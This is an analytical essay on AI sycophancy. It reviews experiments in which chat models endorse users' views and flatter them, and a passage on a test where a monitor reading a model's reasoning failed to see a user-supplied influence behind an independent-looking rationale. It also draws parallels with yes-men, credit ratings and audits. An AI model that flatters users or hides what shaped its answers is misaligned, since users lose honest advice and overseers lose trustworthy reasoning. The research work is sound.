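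*Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation* describes one person's study of eight models from three vendors in 14 short scenarios. In one scenario, all eight reinforced a user's compulsive checking. Under strict scoring, seven accepted the role of a person's only support in a crisis. The study is very small and these behaviours are not quite sycophancy, but they appeared in products from all three vendors. None of these tests is as broad as Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models.

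### Flattery that customers would miss

Users noticed the flattery in the April update because its praise was absurd. They now know to look for gushing compliments, so vendors have a strong reason to remove them. Vendors have less reason to remove quieter forms of agreement, such as calmly helping someone plan something unwise without mentioning the main objection, because these give users nothing to post online.

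The Astra card contains a hint that quiet agreement can be hard to detect. In one test, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", OpenAI adds something to a health question, apparently the patient's own view. A second model reads Astra's written reasoning and judges whether the addition influenced the answer. The addition shifted Astra's answers, but OpenAI found that the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it, though Astra's final answers acknowledged the addition more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The test measures how well a monitor can detect an influence, so it doesn't show how often Astra gives in to patients who are wrong.

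OpenAI also counts it as progress that Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. That is an improvement if the caveats were needless, but dropping a needed caveat to please the user would be sycophantic. A published sycophancy score would help customers tell which has happened.

The restraint is weakest where customers can't check the advice. A business strategy may fail because of a new competitor or a recession, and the owner never learns what a franker adviser would have said. Suppose flattery lowers the success rate of new ventures from 50% to 45%. By a standard statistical calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,560 ventures advised by a flattering model and as many advised by a franker one. No ordinary customer sees that many ventures. A large vendor might be able to collect enough results by asking users months later how their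 ventures had turned out.

Customers can still test whether a model tends to agree with them, even if they don't know which advice is right. A manager could ask whether to enter a new market, once as a supporter of the idea and once as an opponent, giving the same facts in separate conversations with memory switched off. If the recommendation changes with the manager's stated view, the model is agreeing with the manager. A purchasing department could repeat this with several hundred past decisions before choosing a vendor. People seeking personal advice, such as whether to leave a marriage, are much less likely to run such a test.

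## Do users prefer models that flatter them?

Experiments published in 2026 seem to support both the industry's critics and those who expect customers to keep flattery in check. In the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic model, although it made them less willing to apologise after a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred the less sycophantic of two versions, and that its advice moved them away from their first inclination.

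### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as forging a signature. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a report on the published study, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

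The 49% probably means percentage points. On the general requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and The Decoder reports a rate 48% higher for the models. The preprint labels each model's result as a difference from the 39%, which implies a rate of about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would give about 58%. The Decoder's figures for the three sets of messages are 48%, 51% and 47%, which average 48.7%, so the 49% looks like a plain average of the three.

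Only the general requests offer a real comparison with people. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed, and the 47% for harmful actions is the models' rate alone. For the requests and the harmful actions, the researchers also left out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's actions, which left a typical model with only 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng and colleagues counted the unclear answers in several other ways and still found the models more approving than people, so it is more certain that the models approve more often than how much more often they do.

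They then tested how such approval affects people. The October 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The *Science* version added a third, which varied whether participants believed the advice came from a person or an AI, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

In one of the original experiments, 804 people read about a dispute in which Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They imagined being the poster, then read either GPT-4o's answer or a rewritten answer that agreed with the Reddit users. In the other, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in some conversations and as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable in the rest.

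After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. For the imagined disputes, the differences were 62% and 28%. The Decoder reports that when participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

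People nevertheless liked the sycophantic version better. In both preprint experiments, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it 6 to 9% more. Their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live experiment. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the critical version, which suggests that many did not notice the flattery. Neither a machine-like tone nor telling people that an AI had written the answer reduced its effect on their judgment.

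However, the live experiment can't show that flattery made anyone's judgment worse. Participants brought ambiguous conflicts in which some of them may well have been right, and the critical version found fault regardless. If people who consulted nobody rated their own conduct 5 out of 7, and the critical version lowered that to 4 while the sycophantic one left it at 5, the experiment would show a one-point gap even though flattery had changed nothing. The imagined disputes are better evidence because the Reddit verdict gives a standard to judge against, though participants were not defending their own behaviour.

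Cheng and colleagues also checked that their sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so in effect they compared an ordinary model with an unusually harsh one. Many people would choose the ordinary model even if they didn't want to be flattered.

### A choice among three assistants

A fairer comparison needs a model that neither takes the user's side nor attacks it. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built three assistants from GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that supported the user's views, a challenging one that questioned them, and a neutral one that offered several perspectives. Because GPT-4o tends to agree even without instructions, they had a model remove any validating language from the neutral assistant's answers.

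In one of their studies, 500 people described a personal situation and had three exchanges with each assistant, in random order and without labels. They then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order made a clear difference.

People who chose the agreeable assistant mostly said it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave objective advice.

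Two smaller studies by the same team help explain this. In one, 228 people said what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, and they valued care and recognition much more from friends and family than from an AI. In the other, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher on care and recognition, and about the same on practical advice. People seem to like it because it gives them care and recognition they had not expected from software.

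The other 45.4%, a large group for a vendor to serve, preferred one of the two franker assistants after only a few minutes. Some of the 54.6% majority may also have wanted warmth more than agreement. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, but removing validating language from the neutral one might also have removed sentences such as "That sounds painful." An assistant that showed sympathy without taking sides would have tested this directly.

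Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants had 12 conversations with one of the three assistants, except for a control group, which had none. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do some harm. People who used the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice than people who used the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to their close friends and family.

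These results are evidence against Piper's guess that flattery, like the sweeter Coke, appeals in a quick comparison but becomes tiresome over time. Over 12 sessions, people in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood. Their mood after the conversations stayed level or declined slightly, whereas her analogy suggests growing irritation. Dropout rates did not differ significantly among the three assistants, but participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing all the sessions, so the study can't show whether they would have come back unpaid.

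The harm was modest. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

In a further experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did, and were no worse at taking that person's point of view. Blame is different from willingness to apologise, so this result doesn't contradict the *Science* study. But it makes it more likely that the critical version caused part of the difference Cheng and colleagues measured.

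### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included people who received no advice. Each of their 1,510 participants, all American adults, made ten decisions from a list of 30 that economists commonly study. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill and judging an economic policy, and many involved real money.

Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first talked for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The only difference was that the sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Every participant went through all three conditions.

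Without a conversation, the choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices on a task vary). After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Economists call this depolarisation. If the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the gap would have grown.

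Even so, the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but the other 38% apparently included points that people had missed. When one participant was leaning toward taking on many paid counting jobs, the chatbot agreed that this would earn more, then warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected.

In the more sycophantic version, the supporting share rose to 77% and the gap shrank by 0.03 standard deviations, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra flattery removed the effect of the advice but did not leave people more extreme than if they had consulted nobody.

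The 0.22 figure may overstate the ordinary chatbot's effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so a little random switching between them brings the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann measured people's confidence in their choices for those tasks, instead of the choices themselves, the reduction fell to 0.13.

Moving toward the middle is also not clearly an improvement. It seems to have been one on tasks with a correct answer, since the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. But a decision about how much to give a stranger can't be checked against a correct answer.

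After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. Overall they wanted the same one 65% of the time, but the figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. That difference is weak evidence by itself because it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

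The underlying model mattered more than flattery. Participants were 5.6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. For decisions like these, a vendor would probably gain more customers by building a better model than by making the existing one more flattering.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than other participants did. This is the opposite of the pattern they were checking for, in which the people most likely to use AI are the ones it misleads. Participants were keenest to talk to the chatbot about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen when the task raised a moral question.

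### Other models and the experts' forecast

The test of 54 other models makes it less likely that these results depend on the two models in the experiment. All 54 gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none reached the level of the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy rose slightly from 2024 on, but chance alone would produce a trend of that size about one time in seven. Even if the trend is real, models would need about ten years at that pace to become as sycophantic as the version that removed the benefit of the advice.

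The researchers gave every model the same short system prompt, so the scores don't reflect the prompts and memories that vendors add to their products. They also collected answers from ChatGPT itself as a check on one vendor. About a quarter of the replies contained no considerations on either side, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced. This choice is reasonable, but it pulls the scores toward the middle and may hide part of a trend.

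Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3% expected it to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The experiment found the opposite, and only 10% predicted an opposite effect that large. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones. Since most of these experts misjudged how people would respond to the chatbot's advice, expert concern about sycophancy is not good evidence of how much harm it does.

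### Confidence from selected evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a case in which an ordinary chatbot made people more confident without improving their understanding. The study used a well-known puzzle in which a player sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and tries to discover the rule behind them. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and then look for examples that fit.

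A chatbot that supplies examples to fit a player's guess can mislead even a perfectly rational player. Suppose a player thinks the rules "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and one in ten random sequences of even numbers goes up by two. The chatbot shows 8, 10 and 12. If the player assumes this is a random example of the true rule, it is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, so the probability of that rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. But if the chatbot picked both examples to fit the player's guess, it would have shown them under either rule, so they are not evidence for either one and the probability should still be 50%.

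Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Suppose rational people each tell the chatbot one guess, and they choose a guess more often the more likely they think it is. If the chatbot answers with examples that fit the guess, the group's average belief doesn't move toward the truth, but each person grows surer of their own guess as the examples accumulate.

In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. When the chatbot had no instructions on choosing examples, 5.9% of players found the rule, and confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When it showed random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points, because random examples soon contradict a narrow guess. When it was told to choose examples that fit the player's guess, 8.4% found the rule, about as few as with no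 instructions.

In another group, whose chatbot praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% found the rule. With about 100 people in each group, the gap between 5.9% and 11.8% could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the praise itself did harm. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments best predicted a chatbot's effect on decisions, while flattering language predicted it least. The omissions that customers are least likely to notice may therefore matter more than the praise.

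The puzzle experiment also casts doubt on one of Conlon and Schwardmann's arguments. They concluded that the ordinary chatbot's advice was informative, even on matters of preference, because people felt more certain of their choices after talking to it. But their more sycophantic version raised certainty further and reduced errors less. Both good information and one-sided information can make people more certain, so higher certainty is poor evidence of good advice.

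Batista and Griffiths studied an abstract puzzle with little at stake and had no group that worked alone, so their results don't show that consulting a chatbot is worse than consulting nobody. But their dropout rates do bear on what people prefer. Of those who saw random sequences, 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sequences chosen to fit their guess. This could be because being contradicted puts users off, though people may have left for other reasons.

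### Why the results can all hold

The three studies of preference asked different questions.

| Study | Subject | Sycophantic version compared with | Measure of preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | A conflict from the user's past | A critical version | Stated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher for the sycophantic version |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | A neutral and a challenging version | Stated choice of one to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic version |
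| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 mostly impersonal decisions | An ordinary version, already sycophantic | Choice for a later task, carried out for 1% of people | 1.5 points lower for the more sycophantic version |

The comparison groups alone could explain most of the conflict. In the earlier invented formula for return rates, 50 + 4*s* − *s*², *s* is the amount of flattery. If an ordinary model has an *s* of 2, its return rate is 54%, the highest possible. The rate is 38% for a harsh model with an *s* of −2, 50% for a neutral model with an *s* of 0, and 53% for a more flattering model with an *s* of 3. The same users would then strongly prefer the ordinary model to the harsh one, mildly prefer it to the neutral one, and slightly prefer it to the more flattering one.

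The subject matters too, because a chatbot can often give an investor new information, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account. Its most useful response is to ask how the other person might see the matter, and the sycophantic version in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues did so in fewer than 10% of its answers. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study gave far more space to the opposing side. People's self-image is also more at stake in a quarrel than in a tax estimate.

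Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm in such areas. They cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues. Standard models did not change people's attitudes, but explicitly sycophantic or challenging ones sometimes did. This fits the idea that a typical model does less harm than the extreme versions researchers build for experiments.

Only Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made a choice with consequences, while the others just stated a preference. That is a weak reason to trust their measure most, because the choice had only a 1% chance of affecting one short conversation in a paid experiment. This gave participants some reason to answer honestly, but it is very different from deciding whether to renew a subscription. They also judged one chatbot at a time, whereas participants choosing among three assistants could compare them directly,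 which makes differences in style stand out.

The preferences in the table are all early ones, and none of the experiments lasted long enough to show how people feel about advice once they know how it turned out. The Decoder mentions an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations that found cases where the model had undermined users' ability to make decisions. Users had at first rated even these conversations positively.

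The experiments give vendors little reason to make their models more flattering. On personal matters, however, most people chose the sycophantic assistant over a neutral one, so vendors have a reason to hesitate before making their models much franker there. In impersonal decisions, users seem to lose little from current levels of sycophancy as long as the model still mentions the other side.

### A field experiment that could settle the question

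A vendor could test this on paying customers who decide for themselves whether to come back. It would invite new subscribers to join a trial and randomly assign them to the current model or a franker one. The franker model would be just as warm and capable, but trained to raise the strongest point against the user's view. The trial wouldn't need a more flattering version to answer the commercial question, and leaving one out would avoid exposing people to extra harm.

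The trial should last at least a year, so that customers have time to see results and consider a competitor. The vendor would keep recording renewals and usage. Independent researchers would ask participants after three, six and twelve months what they had decided, how it had turned out and whether they regretted it. For quarrels, the researchers would also need to hear from some of the other people involved. They should analyze personal and work questions separately, because existing experiments suggest that the answer differs between them.

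ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so finding enough people for such a test would not be an obstacle. If 80% of subscribers normally renew, the vendor would need about 25,600 people on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in the renewal rate. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and it would need much of the same data to do that well.

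Randomly assigning customers to two versions of a model would miss the effect of reputation. Users got the April update withdrawn by sharing screenshots, and screenshots reach customers on both versions. To measure that effect, the vendor would have to release the versions in different countries and compare the countries, which would be less precise because there are far fewer countries than customers.

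If users of the franker version made better decisions but renewed less often, the critics would be right that candour loses customers. If they renewed at least as often, vendors could make their models franker without losing renewals. Renewals might also fall in the first few months and then recover as people saw which advice had helped them. In that case, a vendor that relied on a two-week A/B test would reject the version its customers would have preferred by the end of the year.

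## What other markets for paid advice show

The chatbot experiments ended before anyone could see how the advice turned out, but older markets for paid advice have longer records. Economists can compare a credit rating with whether the borrower later defaulted, or a pollution audit with a second measurement at the same chimney. In both markets, the adviser often works for the company it is supposed to judge, and its reports tend to favor that company. Two economic models help explain why advisers favor a client's view even when the client wants the truth.

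### Why subordinates agree with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms that have to judge their workers' performance subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post about the paper on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains its logic using a boss who wants to know some number and has to motivate an employee to research it. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only pay more the closer the employee's estimate is to the boss's own rougher one. This rewards careful research, because two good estimates of the same number tend to be close, but it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks.

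In an invented example, an analyst and a manager each estimate sales of a new product. The analyst's research gives 100,000 units, with a typical error of 6,000. The manager expects 115,000, with a typical error of 8,000. The analyst gathers from remarks in meetings that the manager expects about 115,000, though such hints are typically off by 5,000.

The analyst is paid for matching the manager's figure, so they do best by reporting their best guess of it. The research predicts that figure with a typical error of 10 (the square root of 6² + 8²), and the hint with a typical error of 5. Weighting each by one over its squared error gives the research a fifth of the weight and the hint four fifths, so the analyst reports 112. If the manager takes this for an honest finding and combines it with their own estimate, they plan for about 113, compared with about 105 if the analyst had honestly reported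 100.

A manager who suspects flattery can't easily undo it. They would need to know exactly what hint the analyst picked up, and a mistake of 5 about the hint would throw off their reconstruction of the research by 20. If the manager announces the figure of 115, the research gets no weight and the analyst has no reason to do it. Overcoming Bias concludes that a manager in this position should hide their opinion for as long as possible. People who ask a chat model for advice often put their opinion in the question.

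Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether, because honest reports can be worth more than the extra effort it induces. The nearest equivalent for an AI vendor would be to stop rewarding a model for users' approval, even if that made the model less helpful in other ways.

Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that the market already punishes this behaviour, because firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, whereas government has no such automatic check. That is plausible when bad decisions show up quickly in the accounts. But Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, find that competition for promotion turns employees into yes-men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives afterwards. In those conditions, a firm may be unable to trace its losses to the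 advice that caused them.

### When customers take agreement for quality

The boss in Prendergast's model deliberately pays for reports close to their own estimate, but customers can also reward agreement without meaning to. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows this in a model of news outlets. A reader who can't tell how good an outlet is will reasonably trust it more if its reports match what they already thought likely. Outlets therefore slant their reports toward readers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality, even though the slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

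The same reasoning applies to advisers. Suppose a customer is 80% sure that a plan will succeed. They think the adviser is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or an ordinary adviser, who is right 90% of the time. If the adviser endorses the plan, the customer's estimate of the probability that the adviser is an expert rises from 50% to 52%. If the adviser predicts failure, that estimate falls to 43%. The customer wants only accurate advice, and is right to draw these conclusions if advisers report honestly.

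Now suppose an ordinary adviser's analysis points to failure. Even allowing for the customer's 80% confidence that the plan will succeed, it has a 69% chance of failing. An adviser who cares only about reputation will still endorse the plan if the customer will never learn the outcome. If the customer is certain to learn it, honesty is better for the adviser's reputation, because a wrong prediction would expose the adviser as ordinary. In this example, honesty becomes the better choice once the customer has about a 30% chance of learning the outcome.

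The model could help explain why participants in the *Science* study who saw the flattering version called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as those who saw the critical version. It also means that asking users to rate accuracy instead of enjoyment wouldn't remove the bias, since they would still judge accuracy partly by what they already believed. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when customers receive independent evidence about the truth. Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it, since one outlet's reporting may expose another's slant.

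### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the early 1970s investors paid for ratings, but since then most of the money has come from issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. The issuer wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper. The conflict of interest is especially direct in a type of loan that *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) examines. In about $900 billion of these loans, the interest rate depends entirely on credit ratings, so an agency that downgrades its client may immediately raise the client's interest bill.

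Bond issuers can also choose among rating agencies. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimated each agency's bias toward a given company, and found that the company's new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies biased in its favour. Issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until they had sold the bond. Both patterns were strongest for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default later, although investors took the bias into account.

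Shopping could inflate published ratings even if every agency were honest, because agencies make different mistakes and issuers can pick the ratings that suit them. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, found evidence that money also affects the ratings themselves. In India, issuers that bought other services from a rating agency got higher ratings from it than from agencies without such contracts, yet these issuers defaulted more often. Both differences grew with the amount paid. The defaults make it unlikely that the agency gave higher ratings only because it knew these clients better.

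According to InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* (2011), researchers at three American universities found that rating agencies were harsher on countries and cities, which paid about half as much as some other issuers. Over 30 years, no country rated A defaulted, compared with 1.8% of corporate bonds. This supports the same conclusion as the Indian study, but it is weaker evidence because there are few countries and they differ from companies in many ways besides their fees.

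The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that issuer-paid ratings give the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, lower-rated bonds defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. But an agency that rated every bond one grade too high would still rank them correctly. The inflated grades would do a great deal of harm to investors who bought an unfamiliar product and took its grade at face value, though little to those who knew to subtract a grade.

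Making investors pay for ratings would not necessarily solve the problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds. Although these investors use the ratings they pay for, they have a reason to want inflated ones, which let them earn a high yield without holding the extra capital.

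Competition may not help either. In a theoretical model by Wang and Xu (2015), more competition among issuer-paid agencies makes ratings less accurate. Competition makes them more accurate if the agencies can also publish ratings that nobody ordered, and the agencies report truthfully if a third party pays. The result for issuer-paid ratings differs from Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction because news readers can compare rival reports, whereas an issuer can hide an unfavourable rating.

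### The Gujarat audit experiment

A field experiment in India tested what happens when clients can no longer choose their adviser. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and for years each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

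*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of another system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

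Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, most of them only just, but repeat measurements found 59% of plants above it.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. Honest auditors signing up for the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

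The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, which it mostly reserved for plants far above the limit. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but in the original article the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

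Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each one mattered. But the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a surprise check at one of those plants, which suggests that checking has some effect even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

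In a companion study, they also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more even under the old system, but the higher fees were evidently not enough to keep most of the market honest. They argue that in American finance, too, even a few large firms with valuable reputations did not keep reports reliable without regulation.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, so plants there can no longer choose their auditor. They still pay for their audits, but according to J-PAL the cost is fixed, so they can't bargain over it.

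### When client-paid advice stays truthful

These markets suggest that the payer's ability to replace an adviser who brings bad news matters more than who pays. Most chat users can switch vendors, and because a model's replies vary, they can also ask the same model again until they get the answer they want. If a model advises against a plan 70% of the time and endorses it otherwise, someone who asks up to five times has an 83% chance of getting an endorsement. A user who shows colleagues only that answer is acting like a bond issuer that holds back a poor rating until it has sold the bond. A firm can prevent this by having someone with no stake in the plan ask the question and by keeping every answer.

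Baghai and Becker also found more inflated ratings where the client spent more, but a subscriber paying $20 a month isn't worth flattering individually. Vendors respond to subscribers as a group, through ratings and return rates. A large company or government department has more bargaining power, but how it uses that power depends on what the people making the purchase want. Judging by the Egan-Jones ratings, a manager who needs a written review before the board will release a budget may want a favourable review more than an accurate one, and would be happy for the firm to pay for it.

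Errors in a bond rating can take years to show, so an agency can earn many more fees in the meantime. For AI models, the delay depends on the question. In the example based on Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, honesty was the better strategy once the customer had about a 30% chance of learning the truth. Programmers have a much higher chance than that, but someone who asks whether to forgive a brother probably has a lower one. Follow-up surveys could raise it, though users would judge the outcome partly by what they had hoped for.

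Checking can make up for slow feedback if somebody is willing to pay for it. A firm could copy the Gujarat system by having its own specialists redo a random 20% of the questions its staff put to a model, without seeing the model's answers. If the model had given ten bad answers, there would be an 89% chance that the sample included at least one of them. The checks also need consequences, so the firm could write an accuracy bonus into its contract with the vendor. Penalties do little without checks. Gujarat's old rules threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence, but had little effect because hardly anyone checked the audits. Private users can't run such checks or negotiate such contracts, so they would have to rely on outside testers.

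### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Gujarat study involved a few dozen audit firms, and a dishonest firm could corrupt only the reports on the plants it visited. A chat model has the same bias in every conversation. If ChatGPT's agreeableness tipped one in a thousand of its roughly 900 million weekly users toward a worse decision, that would be 900,000 people a week. Asking the same model for a second opinion adds little, whereas a second auditor might have different habits. But a vendor can correct the model for every user at once. OpenAI replaced the April update in about a day, while Gujarat's statewide reform came six years after its experiment began.

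Models are also much easier to test than people. Checking an auditor's work meant sending engineers to a factory to take new samples, so a plant or regulator hiring an auditor had mostly reputation to go on. A firm choosing an AI model can question it from opposite sides of an issue hundreds of times in an afternoon, whereas a human adviser would soon notice what was happening. The firm can then measure how much the model's answers shift to agree with the questioner. Customers with the staff to run this test lose one of the usual excuses for buying bad advice.

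The largest difference is that a chat model has no pay or career at stake. Prendergast's analyst shades a report to be paid more, and the Gujarat auditors became more honest once their pay no longer depended on the plant. A chat model's tendency to agree comes from training, so if an employer rather than the user paid for it, its answers would stay the same until the vendor retrained it or gave it different instructions.

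Any reform therefore has to work through the vendor, which does have revenue to protect. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate. Few customers could put a comparable share of an AI vendor's income at stake. A firm that wants to pay for accuracy would have to be a very large customer or join with others that do.

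## What government buyers select for

Governments are among the few customers large enough to make accurate advice profitable to sell. Whether they do depends on what officials want from a model, and three things that might please them are easy to confuse.

An official may enjoy flattery, such as hearing that a draft speech is superb, or may want a model to agree with official views, for instance by confirming that a sentencing reform has cut crime when the evidence is mixed. Both are forms of sycophancy. A government may also ask a vendor to let it use a model for any purpose it chooses, but the vendor's reply is not evidence of whether the model is sycophantic. For example, a vendor could accept every military use and still supply a model that tells a general his plan will fail.

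Agreement with official views can be hard to spot because the person who holds the view may not be in the conversation. If a ministry instructs a model to defend its sentencing reform, the model contradicts an analyst who doubts the reform rather than flattering them. A test that varies only the user's opinion would miss the model's deference to the ministry.

### How US agencies buy chat models

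American agencies often get chat models through an intermediary. The General Services Administration (GSA) makes purchasing agreements that cover many agencies at once. In August 2025, GSA and Anthropic announced one to supply Claude to all three branches of government, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Agencies can also reach models through USAi, a GSA service. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has its own platform, GenAI.mil. In July 2025, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

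Shared platforms make it easy to replace a vendor. When President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, GSA announced the same day that USAi, its shared AI platform, would suspend all of the company's models. In older markets for advice, the payer's power to replace an adviser mattered more than who paid. A shared platform lets one office use that power for many agencies at once.

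Agencies are also under pressure to adopt AI quickly. When the White House (2025) announced new policies on using and buying AI in April, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". An agency that must show that its staff use AI has a reason to choose a model they enjoy using.

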